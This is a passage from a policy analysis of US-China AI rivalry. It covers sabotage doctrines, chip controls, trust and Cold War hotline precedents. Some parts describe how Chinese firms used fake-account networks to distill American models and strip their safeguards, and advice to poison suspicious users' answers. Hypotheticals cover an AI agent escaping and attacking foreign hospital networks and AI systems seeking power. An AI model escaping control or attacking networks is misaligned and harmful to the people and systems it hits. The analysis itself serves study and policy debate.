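In the testimony, Mahmood also suggests giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small Commerce Department office that tests AI models, $50 million to $100 million a year. The center has received only $30 million since 2023.

None of these proposals would damage a Chinese system. Most would make American laboratories harder to penetrate, roughly the opposite of what MAIM's supporters want. The proposed intelligence estimate would cover how far the Chinese state supports the campaign, how much the thefts have improved Chinese models and what China's leaders intend. Mahmood is therefore asking the government to establish several facts that the case for going on offense depends on.

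Mahmood also worries that Beijing could nationalize its AI industry. All Chinese organizations together own about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google, and it is split among dozens of developers. Pooling it would let China compete better. Tighter American controls would presumably make pooling more attractive, so degrading China's AI could help create the single state-run project that advocates of degradation fear.

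### Denial as the milder course

Refusing to supply Chinese developers has obvious advantages over attacking them. Nobody dies, the United States acts within its own laws, and it can reverse the policy. In *Sharper* (2026), a digest of the think tank CNAS's work on China, researchers Janet Egan and Michelle Nie want Washington to go much further and restrict the machines that make chips as well as the chips themselves. They argue that restricting the machines limits what China can produce for years, while a ban on selling chips affects only its current purchases.

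The Trump administration has been less consistent. In January 2026 it began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip to Chinese buyers case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Egan and James Sanders objected that such sales threaten one of America's main advantages.

Chinese companies have also found ways around the controls. According to Just Security, they have stockpiled and smuggled chips, set up front companies, rented computers in third countries and carried training data to data centers in Southeast Asia. A senior American official said in February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* treats distillation as the latest of these workarounds. A company that cannot get enough computing power can instead copy some of what American companies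 produced with theirs.

### The dispute over distillation

In February 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disclosed large-scale attempts to extract their models' abilities. Anthropic described commercial middlemen who ran networks of fake accounts and replaced banned accounts within hours. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges with Claude and concentrated on coding and the use of software tools. DeepSeek had Claude judge answers so it could train its own model on the judgments.

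The White House took up the complaint in April, and the three security agencies followed on September 8 with their accusation against six firms and their advice to alter suspicious users' answers. Just Security had already published a plan for stronger penalties in three phases:

1. The Commerce Department would put DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax on its trade blacklist.
2. The president would declare a national emergency over the theft of AI capabilities. The government could then stop American cloud companies from providing these developers with computing power for training, and sanction individual executives and engineers.
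3. If the developers still did not stop, full sanctions would freeze their assets in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with them.

The phases are meant to preserve leverage. Imposing every measure at once would invite retaliation and leave Washington with nothing more to threaten, while a gradual approach gives the companies a reason to change course. The plan recommends that officials justify each step by what the companies did rather than by rivalry with China. Washington has hesitated at the start, holding off on blacklisting DeepSeek in June.

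Nobody knows how much distillation helps Chinese developers. Mahmood argues that it explains most of their success, because the best Chinese models have trailed American ones by a steady few months, which independent research would be unlikely to produce. But a steady lag could also come from reading American research and seeing which methods work. The testimony concedes that the effect is hard to estimate, and Just Security says the same about individual campaigns.

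Safety is another argument for stopping distillation. A distilled model can keep much of the original's ability while losing some of its safeguards. If its developer then releases it openly, anyone can use it, including people who want to make biological weapons. China also has reason to worry about this, so talks about shared standards could include distillation, though that is less likely while Washington presents distillation mainly as theft.

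The advice to alter answers also makes it harder for Americans to object to poisoning. Mahmood treats Chinese poisoning of American models as sabotage, but lists "data poisoning" among the defenses American companies can use against distillation. A company that misleads a fraudulent account is at least responding to someone who broke its rules, which an intelligence service corrupting a competitor's training data cannot claim. But if the two governments ever wanted to prohibit poisoning each other's models, they would have to agree on what counts as defense.

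### Can a lead pay for caution?

Slowing China might make AI safer even if China agrees to nothing. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a lead makes it possible to slow down for safety. For example, an American developer seven months ahead could spend three of those months on testing and still release its model before any Chinese company had an equal one. With no lead, the same delay would put it behind. Anthropic has a commercial interest in holding back Chinese competitors, but the argument does not depend on its motives.

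A lead over China improves safety only if American companies use the extra time to be cautious. A developer whose closest competitor is another American company cannot slow down for three months just because Chinese companies are seven months behind. To do so, it would need an agreement with its American competitors or a law that bound them all. Developers can also use a lead only once, and a Chinese company desperate to catch up might skip its own safety tests.

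The argument is also hard to reconcile with Mahmood's claims about distillation. If Chinese companies advance mainly by copying American models, they would slow down whenever the Americans did, and the United States could pause without much further denial. If they would keep advancing on their own, the United States would lose more of its lead by pausing, but stopping distillation would do less to prevent that. The case for a longer lead therefore depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American models, which its advocates don't know.

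### Does a lead give leverage?

Many advocates of denial also assume that a lead would give Washington more leverage in negotiations. It could offer China more chips, or an end to sanctions, in exchange for commitments on safety. Just Security's plan is a small-scale version of this, since the pressure would ease if the companies verifiably stopped distilling.

So far Washington has mostly eased export restrictions in exchange for economic benefits. It agreed to allow sales of H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. As part of a trade truce, it suspended until November 2026 a rule that automatically extends export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. These concessions show that Washington can use export restrictions in bargaining, but neither secured a commitment on AI safety.

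China also has leverage. The United States cannot separate enough heavy rare earths, which manufacturers need for many advanced products, and has little protection against a long Chinese export ban. Just Security describes such a ban as Beijing's most consequential way to retaliate.

A lead is also useful in bargaining only if the country that holds it is willing to give some of it up. Strategists who think every advanced chip sold to China endangers the United States will oppose the concessions that might persuade Beijing to sign an agreement. An American government with a larger lead may also feel less need for one.

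The weaker side has its own reason to refuse an agreement to freeze AI at present levels, which would make its disadvantage permanent. The United States would keep more than five times as much high-end computing power as China. China has long made a similar objection to joining nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia, whose arsenals are far larger than its own.

Weaker powers sometimes accept such terms. In the Washington naval treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to limit its battleship tonnage to three-fifths of what Britain and the United States were each allowed. It agreed because it feared that the Americans would gain a larger lead in an open race, and because they promised not to build new fortified bases across much of the western Pacific. Japan later decided it could do better alone, and in 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

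China might accept a similar bargain in AI if it expected to fall further behind without one. American intelligence agencies believe China hopes to lead the world by 2030, which gives it a reason to wait. Effective denial could weaken that hope. Moonshot AI fears it will release new models half as often, which suggests that chip controls can hurt. But they also encourage China to make its own chips, and each success weakens the next American threat.

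The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* rejects the whole approach. It compares the American strategy of maximum speed and chip denial to the atomic bomb and space races, and argues that the strategy is based on a wrong view of the AI competition. Stokes's doubts about China's interest in AGI support this criticism. If Beijing mainly wants useful AI throughout its economy, it may not give up much to catch up in a race to AGI that it cares less about.

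These difficulties mostly concern agreements that would limit how far each country can advance. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Stokes and Daniel Remler, a colleague at CNAS, urged him to discuss military AI with Xi and to seek measures that would prevent accidents without setting unrealistic limits on innovation. A country that is behind could accept such measures without agreeing to stay behind, but Washington would not need a lead to negotiate them.

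## The view that sabotage doctrines destroy the trust cooperation needs

Even modest measures to prevent accidents require each government to believe some of what the other tells it. Critics of sabotage doctrines think public threats weaken this trust even if no one carries them out. If the critics are right, Americans can make China less likely to report an AI accident just by publishing plans to disable Chinese AI.

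### Why expectations matter

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use simple game theory to ask when a country should hold back from a race. They score each outcome for one country, where higher is better, and caution that only the order of the scores matters.

| What the country does | What its rival does | Score according to advocates of racing | Score according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
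|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 5 |
| Races | Holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 1 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 |

Under the payoffs that advocates assign, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust cannot solve it, because a country certain of its rival's restraint would still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs are wrong. They argue that a hasty race would endanger the winner too, that a short lead might not bring dominance, and that two countries that both hold back can work together on safety.

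Under their scores, a country should match its rival, whether that means holding back or racing. Taken literally, the numbers imply that a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will do the same. A threat that convinced Beijing of American hostility could lower its estimate of that chance below one in three.

Supporters of MAIM could use the same table to defend threats of sabotage. A country that expects its rival to sabotage any bid for dominance has less to gain from racing, so it may hold back even if it has little trust in the rival. The two camps therefore disagree about whether such threats do more to reduce the reward for racing or to reduce each country's expectation that the other will hold back.

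### Why a threat could invite an early attack

Within days of the MAIM proposal's publication in March 2025, RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the proposal could make war more likely. Mazarr restated their reasons in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

A country that reached superintelligence could probably block any later attack on its AI, so a rival that wants to stop it has to attack before then. Since neither side can be sure how close the other is, a worried government will be tempted to attack too early. Expecting this, the target has reason to rush through the dangerous period or hide its progress, which makes the rival even less certain. The RAND analysts expected both sides to watch each other with an intensity "verging on paranoia" and feared a "hair-trigger balance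 of AI terror".

They also argued that the threat was not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The threat could still create the hair trigger they feared, because military planners prepare for attacks they consider unlikely. A threat could be too weak to stop a project but alarming enough to make its owners hide it, which would be the worst combination for cooperation.

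Mazarr thinks MAIM also reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, because it relies on striking first rather than on the ability to retaliate. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, while protecting their own systems in case the promise fails. Like Wildeford and Delaney, he doesn't expect any single moment to clearly justify an attack. If one country did suddenly leap ahead, the promise would matter most and be hardest to keep.

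### Buying time

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more open to deterrence. They think threats of sabotage could slow the most advanced projects for a while, giving researchers and governments time to make AI safer. The case for threats would be strongest if a catastrophe or a rival's dominance were imminent and nobody had a better way to prevent it. They doubt the delay would last, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers do without the huge data centers that are easiest to attack.

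The risk of war could also grow. As laboratories improved their defenses, partly by using AI to find and fix software flaws, cyberattacks and covert sabotage might stop working. A government that wanted to keep its threat credible would then have only missiles left. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government firing at a data center where it wrongly believes its rival is training its best model, perhaps because the rival has started to hide its work. A country that had never accepted the logic of MAIM could also provoke an attack without understanding the danger.

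Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that countries locked in a long standoff would want AI systems that could prevail over a hostile power, and might end up with systems that seek power for themselves. But they are unsure how much a standoff would add to this risk, because countries would probably train AI to favor their own interests anyway. They can't say whether deterrence or an open race carries the higher risk of nuclear war.

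Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that deterrence and cooperation might work well together, since deterrence would provide more time and cooperation would get more safety work done each year. But they warn that too much hostility could undermine most cooperation. That could easily cancel the benefit of the extra time. If threats doubled the time available but cut the yearly rate of progress by three-quarters, researchers would finish only half as much. They recommend pursuing cooperation with determination and leave open whether governments should pursue deterrence at all.

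### From threat to distrust

Chinese leaders may take a threat as a sign of hostility. MAIM is supposed to restrain both countries, but its supporters have not always described it that way to Americans. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion piece in favor of MAIM, presents it as a way to prevent escalation, but also to "maintain strategic advantage" and "restrict the ambitions of rivals". A Chinese official who read this would have little reason to think MAIM was meant to bind both sides equally.

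The two countries also tend to mean different things by AGI. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Chinese laboratories define it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and see it as one long-term goal among several. To someone who thinks of AGI this way, an American threat to stop it sounds like a threat to ordinary economic progress. Peng Jiahao, a researcher in Shanghai, made a similar complaint about the CNAS report to the news outlet 看看新闻, comparing AGI to the internet. Comments like Peng's show that some Chinese readers see hostility in these proposals, but not how much weight officials give them.

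A threatened government also has a practical reason to hide, scatter or fortify its data centers, whatever it thinks of American intentions. American analysts already recommend this for the United States and can hardly expect China to do less. Mazarr lists "hiding, concealing and dispersing" parts of American AI infrastructure among the ways to discourage an attack. His RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making American AI more resilient.

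Fortifying a data center harms cooperation less than hiding it, because inspectors can still visit a fortified site if they know where it is. Iran restricted nuclear inspections after it was attacked in 2025, so the fear of concealment is reasonable. But there does not seem to be public evidence that China has hidden or moved an AI project because of American talk of sabotage.

Threats could also change how governments interpret accidents. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that governments will find it increasingly hard to tell an AI malfunction from a deliberate attack. AI systems act so fast that officials may have little time to determine which has occurred. MAIM would add to the confusion because, according to its defenders, a saboteur can remain anonymous. An engineer whose training run collapsed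 could not rule out sabotage just because nobody had claimed responsibility.

Dangerous AI errors happen even without a sabotage doctrine. American forces on patrol prepared to board a merchant ship because a chatbot had wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear material, according to a September 2026 CNN report that Chinese state television retold (央视新闻, *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*, 2026). Xiao gives no example of either government blaming an AI failure on the other's sabotage, so this part of the argument is still a forecast.

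Officials who favor talks may also lose influence. Xiao thinks that when politicians describe AI as a race, anyone who proposes cooperation appears to be conceding an advantage. Talk of bombing data centers would presumably make that worse. If the effect were strong, Chinese leaders should have cooled toward cooperation since 2025, but publicly they have not. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* quotes a 2026 speech in which Xi called for "a consensus-based global governance framework". He and Trump agreed that May to start government talks on AI, and in September to set up the incident line. These decisions show that supporters of talks prevailed, but not how much resistance they met.

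Finally, Chinese participants may reasonably come to see safety exchanges as a way to gather intelligence. A government that threatens an AI project has to know where the project is and how far it has advanced. Safety researchers discuss some of the same facts when they compare their models' abilities and test methods. Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report, wants American agencies to determine what intelligence they would need to justify strikes. Even Mazarr, who opposes strikes, wants the United States to have the "maximum possible knowledge" of Chinese AI programs.

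There is little direct evidence that sabotage doctrines have destroyed this trust. Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, had held fourteen rounds of unofficial talks on AI by June 2026, so suspicion has not stopped experts from meeting. It may have made them less frank, which would be hard for an outsider to detect.

If these mechanisms are real, they should do the most harm to verification, which requires the most disclosure, and the least to shared safety tests.

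### How Chinese scholars describe American motives

There appears to be little Chinese-language discussion of MAIM by name. Chinese scholars have written more about its underlying comparison between AI and nuclear weapons.

In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the Nuclear Analogy Trap", 2025), Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University argue that comparing AI to nuclear technology misleads policymakers. Nuclear technology came from secret laboratories and has few uses, while AI spreads through open research and is useful almost everywhere, which they think makes it more like solar power. Nuclear regulators know what the danger is, even if they don't know where to find it, whereas AI regulators and developers are equally unsure what might go wrong. Nuclear rivals also had a clear idea of which lines not to cross, but Su and Jia see no agreed line in AI. If they are right, governments will struggle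 to agree on when MAIM would permit sabotage.

They also reject the comparison between today's rivalry and the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union had almost no economic ties, and the comparison leaves out the many other countries that now matter. Su and Jia worry that treating AI like a nuclear weapon will drive research into secrecy. They think strict controls modeled on nuclear ones would widen the gap between countries that have advanced AI and those that don't.

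Su and Jia apply this criticism to proposals for cooperation too. They question Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's call for AI arms control, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres's 2023 call for an AI agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. Some Chinese opposition to strict international controls would therefore remain even if no American had proposed attacking data centers.

Other scholars argue that Washington wrongly treats any Chinese gain as an American loss. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), Xiao writes that American policy has shifted from governing innovation toward strategic competition. Xiao urges Washington not to view every question of AI governance through "technological containment", and warns that safety cooperation will otherwise become politically difficult when both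 countries most need it.

Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, writes in the same volume that "persistent deficits in strategic trust" complicate arms control. Sun suggests starting with less sensitive subjects, and thinks Trump's wish to be seen as a peace president creates an opening. Neither Xiao nor Sun mentions threats of sabotage in their chapters, although both chapters appeared more than a year after the MAIM proposal. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University is more hopeful about the rivalry as a whole, and calls it "symbiotic competition" because trade, shared dangers and contacts among engineers restrain it.

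Chinese observers also have some grounds for suspecting that American safety talk is a cover for containment. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American chip controls partly to AI safety researchers, who wanted to restrict computing power to stop anyone from misusing advanced AI. Around 2021 and 2022, the effort narrowed to China, and in October 2022 the Biden administration introduced sweeping export controls. Dario Amodei warned in 2017 that a US-China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". His company, Anthropic, now campaigns for strict controls on chip sales to China. Chinese officials may therefore doubt that any limits on computing power Americans propose for safety would apply to countries other than China.

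The Cairo Review goes further and blames American policy for blocking an international system of AI safety. The 2026 agreements suggest this was too pessimistic, but they leave the hardest subjects, such as inspections and limits on computing power, for later.

### Did the distrust come first?

Defenders of sabotage doctrines can reply that the United States and China distrusted each other long before anyone proposed MAIM. Xiao agrees about the history, writing in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that suspicion and fear have long shaped the relationship, and linking American wariness to China's economic and military rise since the early 2000s. The chip controls began more than two years before the MAIM proposal. Each government accuses the other of spying, and they could go to war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. The Cairo Review suggests that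 Beijing might move against Taiwan if it thought American companies were about to reach AGI.

The timing of official talks supports this reply. The May 2026 agreement promised to end a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The freeze followed the Geneva meeting of May 2024 and was ten months old when the MAIM proposal appeared, so the proposal can't have started it. The proposal also didn't prevent the two presidents from agreeing to end the freeze fourteen months later.

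This argument works well against the claim that sabotage doctrines explain the current distrust, but less well against the claim that they add to it. China can respond to chip controls by making its own chips, but a threat of sabotage extends to whatever China builds for itself, so secrecy offers protection that self-reliance does not. Washington can also trade away an export control in a negotiation, and Beijing can confirm the change when the chips arrive. Washington would find it much harder to prove that it had given up a covert plan to disable Chinese data centers.

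### Telling the causes apart

Timing alone can't show how much harm the doctrines do, because their effects overlap with those of other events. In September 2026, for example, Chinese media reported the CNAS discussion of strikes, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, and the two presidents agreed on the incident line.

Behavior that only one cause explains well would be more useful evidence. Chip controls may make a Chinese company want to conceal where it bought its processors, but they give it no reason to put them underground. If China began burying or scattering data centers at great expense, without a commercial motive such as cheaper electricity, fear of attack would be the more likely explanation. Similarly, general distrust should make China reluctant to discuss almost anything. If it kept working on biological safety tests but became unwilling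 to reveal where its computers were, that would suggest a specific fear of sabotage. Chinese negotiators might also say which American actions had changed their position, though they would have reasons to exaggerate.

In January 2026, while the MAIM proposal was still in circulation, Washington relaxed some of its limits on chip sales, and in May the two presidents agreed to talk. This suggests that trade and chips matter more to Beijing than strategists' threats, but the two governments had also reached a broader trade truce.

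Mazarr's proposed promise would allow a cleaner test. If Washington pledged not to attack Chinese AI but kept its chip controls, and China then became more open about its data centers, that would be good evidence that the threats had been doing harm. If China stayed just as secretive, the result would be harder to interpret, because Beijing might not believe the pledge.

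## The view that limited cooperation does not need trust

Several writers on US-China relations think the two governments can cooperate without believing in each other's good intentions, as long as they keep the subject narrow and both face the same danger. If these writers are right, a pledge not to attack Chinese AI would matter less, and public talk of sabotage would do less harm than its critics fear. Such talk would also be less useful than MAIM's supporters hope, because the shared danger already gives both countries a reason to cooperate.

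### Shared vulnerability

In September 2026, days before the two presidents agreed on the incident line, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed a way for the countries to notify each other of serious AI incidents. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua said such a system "doesn't require both sides to first establish strategic mutual trust", only to acknowledge that they share vulnerabilities (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

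If an American AI agent escaped and started attacking Chinese hospital networks, China would want to know whether the attack was deliberate, and the United States would want China to know that it wasn't. Both would gain from a quick message even if they regarded each other as enemies. Enemies may need such a message more than friends do, because they are quicker to assume the worst.

Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du make a similar case to Americans in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026). They argue that Washington can cooperate on safety without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing down. Both countries want to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through third countries and shared software. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026) extends the argument to individuals who might use AI to design a pathogen or attack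 a power grid, whether they live in "Dalian, Dallas, or Delhi".

Zhang and Du concede that reporting a failure benefits everyone but burdens whoever reports it. Shared vulnerability is therefore a better explanation of why each country wants the other to report accidents than of why either would report its own.

Xiao Qian, whose warnings about distrust support the critics of sabotage doctrines, also partly shares this view. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), an essay for the website China-US Focus, Xiao calls strategic mutual trust on AI "unrealistic" for now and recommends limited cooperation on less sensitive subjects, such as exchanging information about AI failures and agreeing on basic safety principles for high-risk uses. The purpose would be "not to establish trust, but to reduce the probability of miscalculation".

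In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao also proposes scenario exercises, which the two countries could run jointly or in parallel, and talks to settle what each side's terms mean. But Xiao calls trust "essential for stability" and hopes small steps will rebuild a little of it. The two essays are compatible if governments can start cooperating without trust but cannot get very far without it.

Even limited cooperation may be difficult to start. Xiao writes that Western officials tend to think rules and transparency can build trust gradually, while Chinese diplomats more often see trust as a precondition for cooperation. George Chen of the Asia Group, an American consultancy, told Lim and Kok that substance in the AI talks "will come only after mutual trust is built". Sun is therefore asking Beijing to depart from its usual approach.

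Xiao does not discuss sabotage doctrines in either essay. The best evidence that rivals can cooperate while preparing to harm each other comes from the Cold War, which Xiao cites as a precedent.

### The 1963 hotline

Washington and Moscow learned how dangerous slow messages could be during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Eight months later they agreed to install a direct line. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), a telegraph cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Each government supplied four sets of teleprinters to the other, so messages could arrive in the sender's language. Each also prepared the secret keys for the messages it would send and gave them to the other government's embassy.

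Both countries continued to plan for nuclear war. The American war plan of the time included options for striking first. The Department of Defense, which was responsible for fighting that war, also ran the American end of the hotline, as its *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977) shows.

Kennedy (1963) called the hotline a "limited but practical step", and it probably lasted because it was so limited. Neither side had to reveal anything about its weapons. Each wanted its messages to get through and could tell for itself if the line stopped working. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the United States used it to explain what its fleet was doing in the Mediterranean, according to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists. In August 1983, negotiators began discussing how to add fax machines, even as the United States was rapidly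 building up its forces and had launched a program that year to shoot down Soviet missiles.

### The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement

American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely enough to risk collision. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to FAS. The resulting rules were about seamanship. According to Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, the main ones are that ships must stay well clear of each other and avoid disrupting the other side's formations, and that surveillance ships must keep their distance. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, writes that the talks took only two nine-day sessions because naval staffs kept them practical and away from political attention.

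The two navies kept preparing to sink each other's ships. In 1986 the US Navy published a strategy for hunting Soviet submarines, including those that carried nuclear missiles, early in a war. This may be the closest Cold War precedent for a public sabotage doctrine, since the Navy announced that it would destroy some of its rival's most valuable weapons. The agreement survived, but the Navy was describing what it would do once a war had begun, whereas MAIM's supporters want states to threaten sabotage in peacetime.

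The US and Soviet navies could enforce the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement without goodwill or inspectors, because a captain can see when another ship comes too close and either fleet could respond in kind if the other broke the rules. The agreement also outlasted the Soviet Union, and American and Russian delegations celebrated its fortieth anniversary together in 2012. The Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022) predicted no such celebration ten years later, with Russia at war in Ukraine.

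### The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment

The third case was the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither ratified it for years, but both said they were complying, and each accused the other of cheating. In Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), American weapons scientists recall about 160 such complaints on file in Geneva.

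Part of the dispute came from geology. Each side estimated the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves. The hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of the waves' energy, so an explosion in Kazakhstan produced stronger signals than one of the same size in Nevada. When American scientists applied their Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton test in Alaska, where the rock absorbs less, it gave an estimate of 300 kilotons. After correcting for this, van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, found that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit, given the expected measurement error.

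In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each exploded a nuclear device at their own test site while scientists from the other country measured the explosion on site. The Americans wanted to show that their preferred method worked, which was to run a cable down a hole near the bomb and measure how fast the shock wave moved along it. Lamb, a physicist, described this as more intrusive than seismic monitoring. The two governments then agreed on verification procedures, and the treaty entered into force in 1990.

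Neither country had stopped developing nuclear weapons. Between 1976 and 1990, the United States conducted about 220 underground nuclear explosions and the Soviet Union about 278. On the day of the Nevada experiment, President Reagan said the United States had to continue testing to keep its arsenal reliable (Reagan Library 1988). One scientist told Los Alamos Science that at an American test a few years earlier, someone had painted "Eat neutrons Ivan" on the container in twelve-inch letters.

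It helped that access was reciprocal, with each side opening its site and bringing its own instruments to the other's. The subject was also narrow, since the scientists were measuring the size of an explosion. The 150-kiloton limit hardly constrained either side's plans, and Van der Vink and Paine think negotiators probably chose it because it would have little effect on the American weapons program. They also argue that distrust was partly a pretext, and that American officials exaggerated the difficulty of verification because they wanted to keep testing.

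Even so, the experiment is weak evidence for cooperation without goodwill. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* calls it a product of the thaw that followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada, thought its main result was the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists. The hotline and the naval rules worked through periods of great hostility, but neither required the two countries to open secret sites. The experiment did, and it took place only after relations had improved. Rivals may be able to exchange warnings without goodwill but need some before they open secret sites to each other.

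### The record of US-China hotlines

China and the United States have had a hotline between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defense departments since 2008, and they added one for cybercrime in 2016. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) shows how rarely such contacts have worked in a crisis.

| Year | Crisis | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days |
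| 2001 | An American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided | China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone | The crew acknowledged American radio messages, then ignored them |
| 2020 | China feared an American attack before the US election | America's top general reassured his Chinese counterpart over the defense line |
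| 2022 | House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan | American defense leaders could not reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The United States shot down a Chinese balloon | China refused the US defense secretary's call |

China's silence on military hotlines is often deliberate. China Brief's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* quotes the Chinese scholar Wang Xue, who writes that China refuses and delays calls "to demonstrate resolve" and apply pressure. According to Freeman and McFarland, Chinese leaders also see crisis lines as "seatbelts for speeders" that encourage American forces to take more risks near China. Chinese officials also need permission from the top before they speak. By contrast, Chinese and Indian commanders along their disputed border can call each other immediately.

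The successful call in 2020 partly supports Sun's view. Freeman and McFarland think China welcomed the call because it believed American military action might be imminent. If Beijing answers when it feels vulnerable, it might also answer a warning about an escaped AI. But in 2020 the Chinese general mainly had to listen. After an AI accident in China, Chinese officials would have to call first and admit a failure, and Freeman and McFarland describe no crisis in which they did anything similar.

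It is less clear whether threats make Beijing more reluctant to talk. In 2021 a Chinese defense spokesperson said Washington "should not claim that it wants to set up a hotline" while strengthening its forces in the region, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021). If Beijing takes the same view of AI, talk of bombing data centers could weaken the incident line, even though a warning requires little trust. But President Eisenhower threatened China with nuclear attack eight times in the 1950s, by some counts, and the two governments still began regular talks, which continued until 1971. By some accounts the talks were little more than "structured shouting matches", but Freeman and McFarland note that they are credited with reducing the risk of war at several points.

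### When the target is also the subject

In the Cold War, each superpower threatened the other's whole country, but their safety agreements gave neither side much information that would help in an attack. A message about fleet movements did not reveal where missiles were. Warships were targets, but they were already in plain view, and the rules on surveillance required observers to keep their distance.

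The Joint Verification Experiment was closer to the problem with AI, because foreign scientists visited a secret site to measure a nuclear explosion. But the United States had not threatened to destroy Soviet test sites if Soviet warheads became too advanced. If it had, Soviet officials might have seen the Americans who came to Semipalatinsk in January 1988 as scouts for an attack.

Inspectors in a safety exchange would want to visit the same data center that saboteurs would want to disable. During the Cold War, a government could make retaliation less likely by reporting an accident over the hotline, because the report showed that it had not attacked. Under a sabotage doctrine, a state threatens to respond to a rival's technical progress, so the rival's honest report that a model has escaped could make an attack more likely.

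The argument from shared vulnerability is therefore strongest for exchanges that reveal little about either side's projects. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests sharing ways to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. It judges safety techniques by how much more capable they would make a rival's AI. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it.

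Rivals can also cooperate to keep dangerous technology from others. Between 1964 and 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union reached an understanding on nuclear sharing in NATO that denied West Germany an independent nuclear force. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) credits this understanding with opening the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Washington and Beijing might similarly agree on how to keep terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons, without discussing where either country trains its models.

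The cyber incidents that concern Zhang and Du are a harder case. Once an AI agent has broken into foreign networks, its government can warn the victims about what the agent is doing without saying where the developer's computers are. The warning would still reveal something about the agent's abilities, but the victims might discover those anyway, and if they heard nothing, they might assume the attack was deliberate. A government could therefore have good reason to warn even a country that had threatened its AI projects, while refusing to let that country's inspectors into a data center.

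## Whether public talk of attack stops governments from negotiating

In September 2026, three weeks after an American strategist publicly discussed military strikes on Chinese data centers, the United States and China agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents. No other episode comes as close to testing the critics' strongest claim, that such talk stops governments from negotiating. The test is crude because many other factors affected relations between the two governments, but the agreement is evidence against that claim.

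| Date in 2026 | Threats and pressure | Talks |
|---|---|---|
| May | | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Beijing and tell their officials to arrange further talks |
| August 27 | CNAS publishes *Superpowers and AGI* | |
| September 3 | Its author, Jacob Stokes, says US agencies should assess what intelligence would justify strikes | |
| September 5 | The Chinese commentator Hu Xijin says China should treat a strike as a declaration of war | |
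| September 8 | US agencies accuse six Chinese firms of distillation | |
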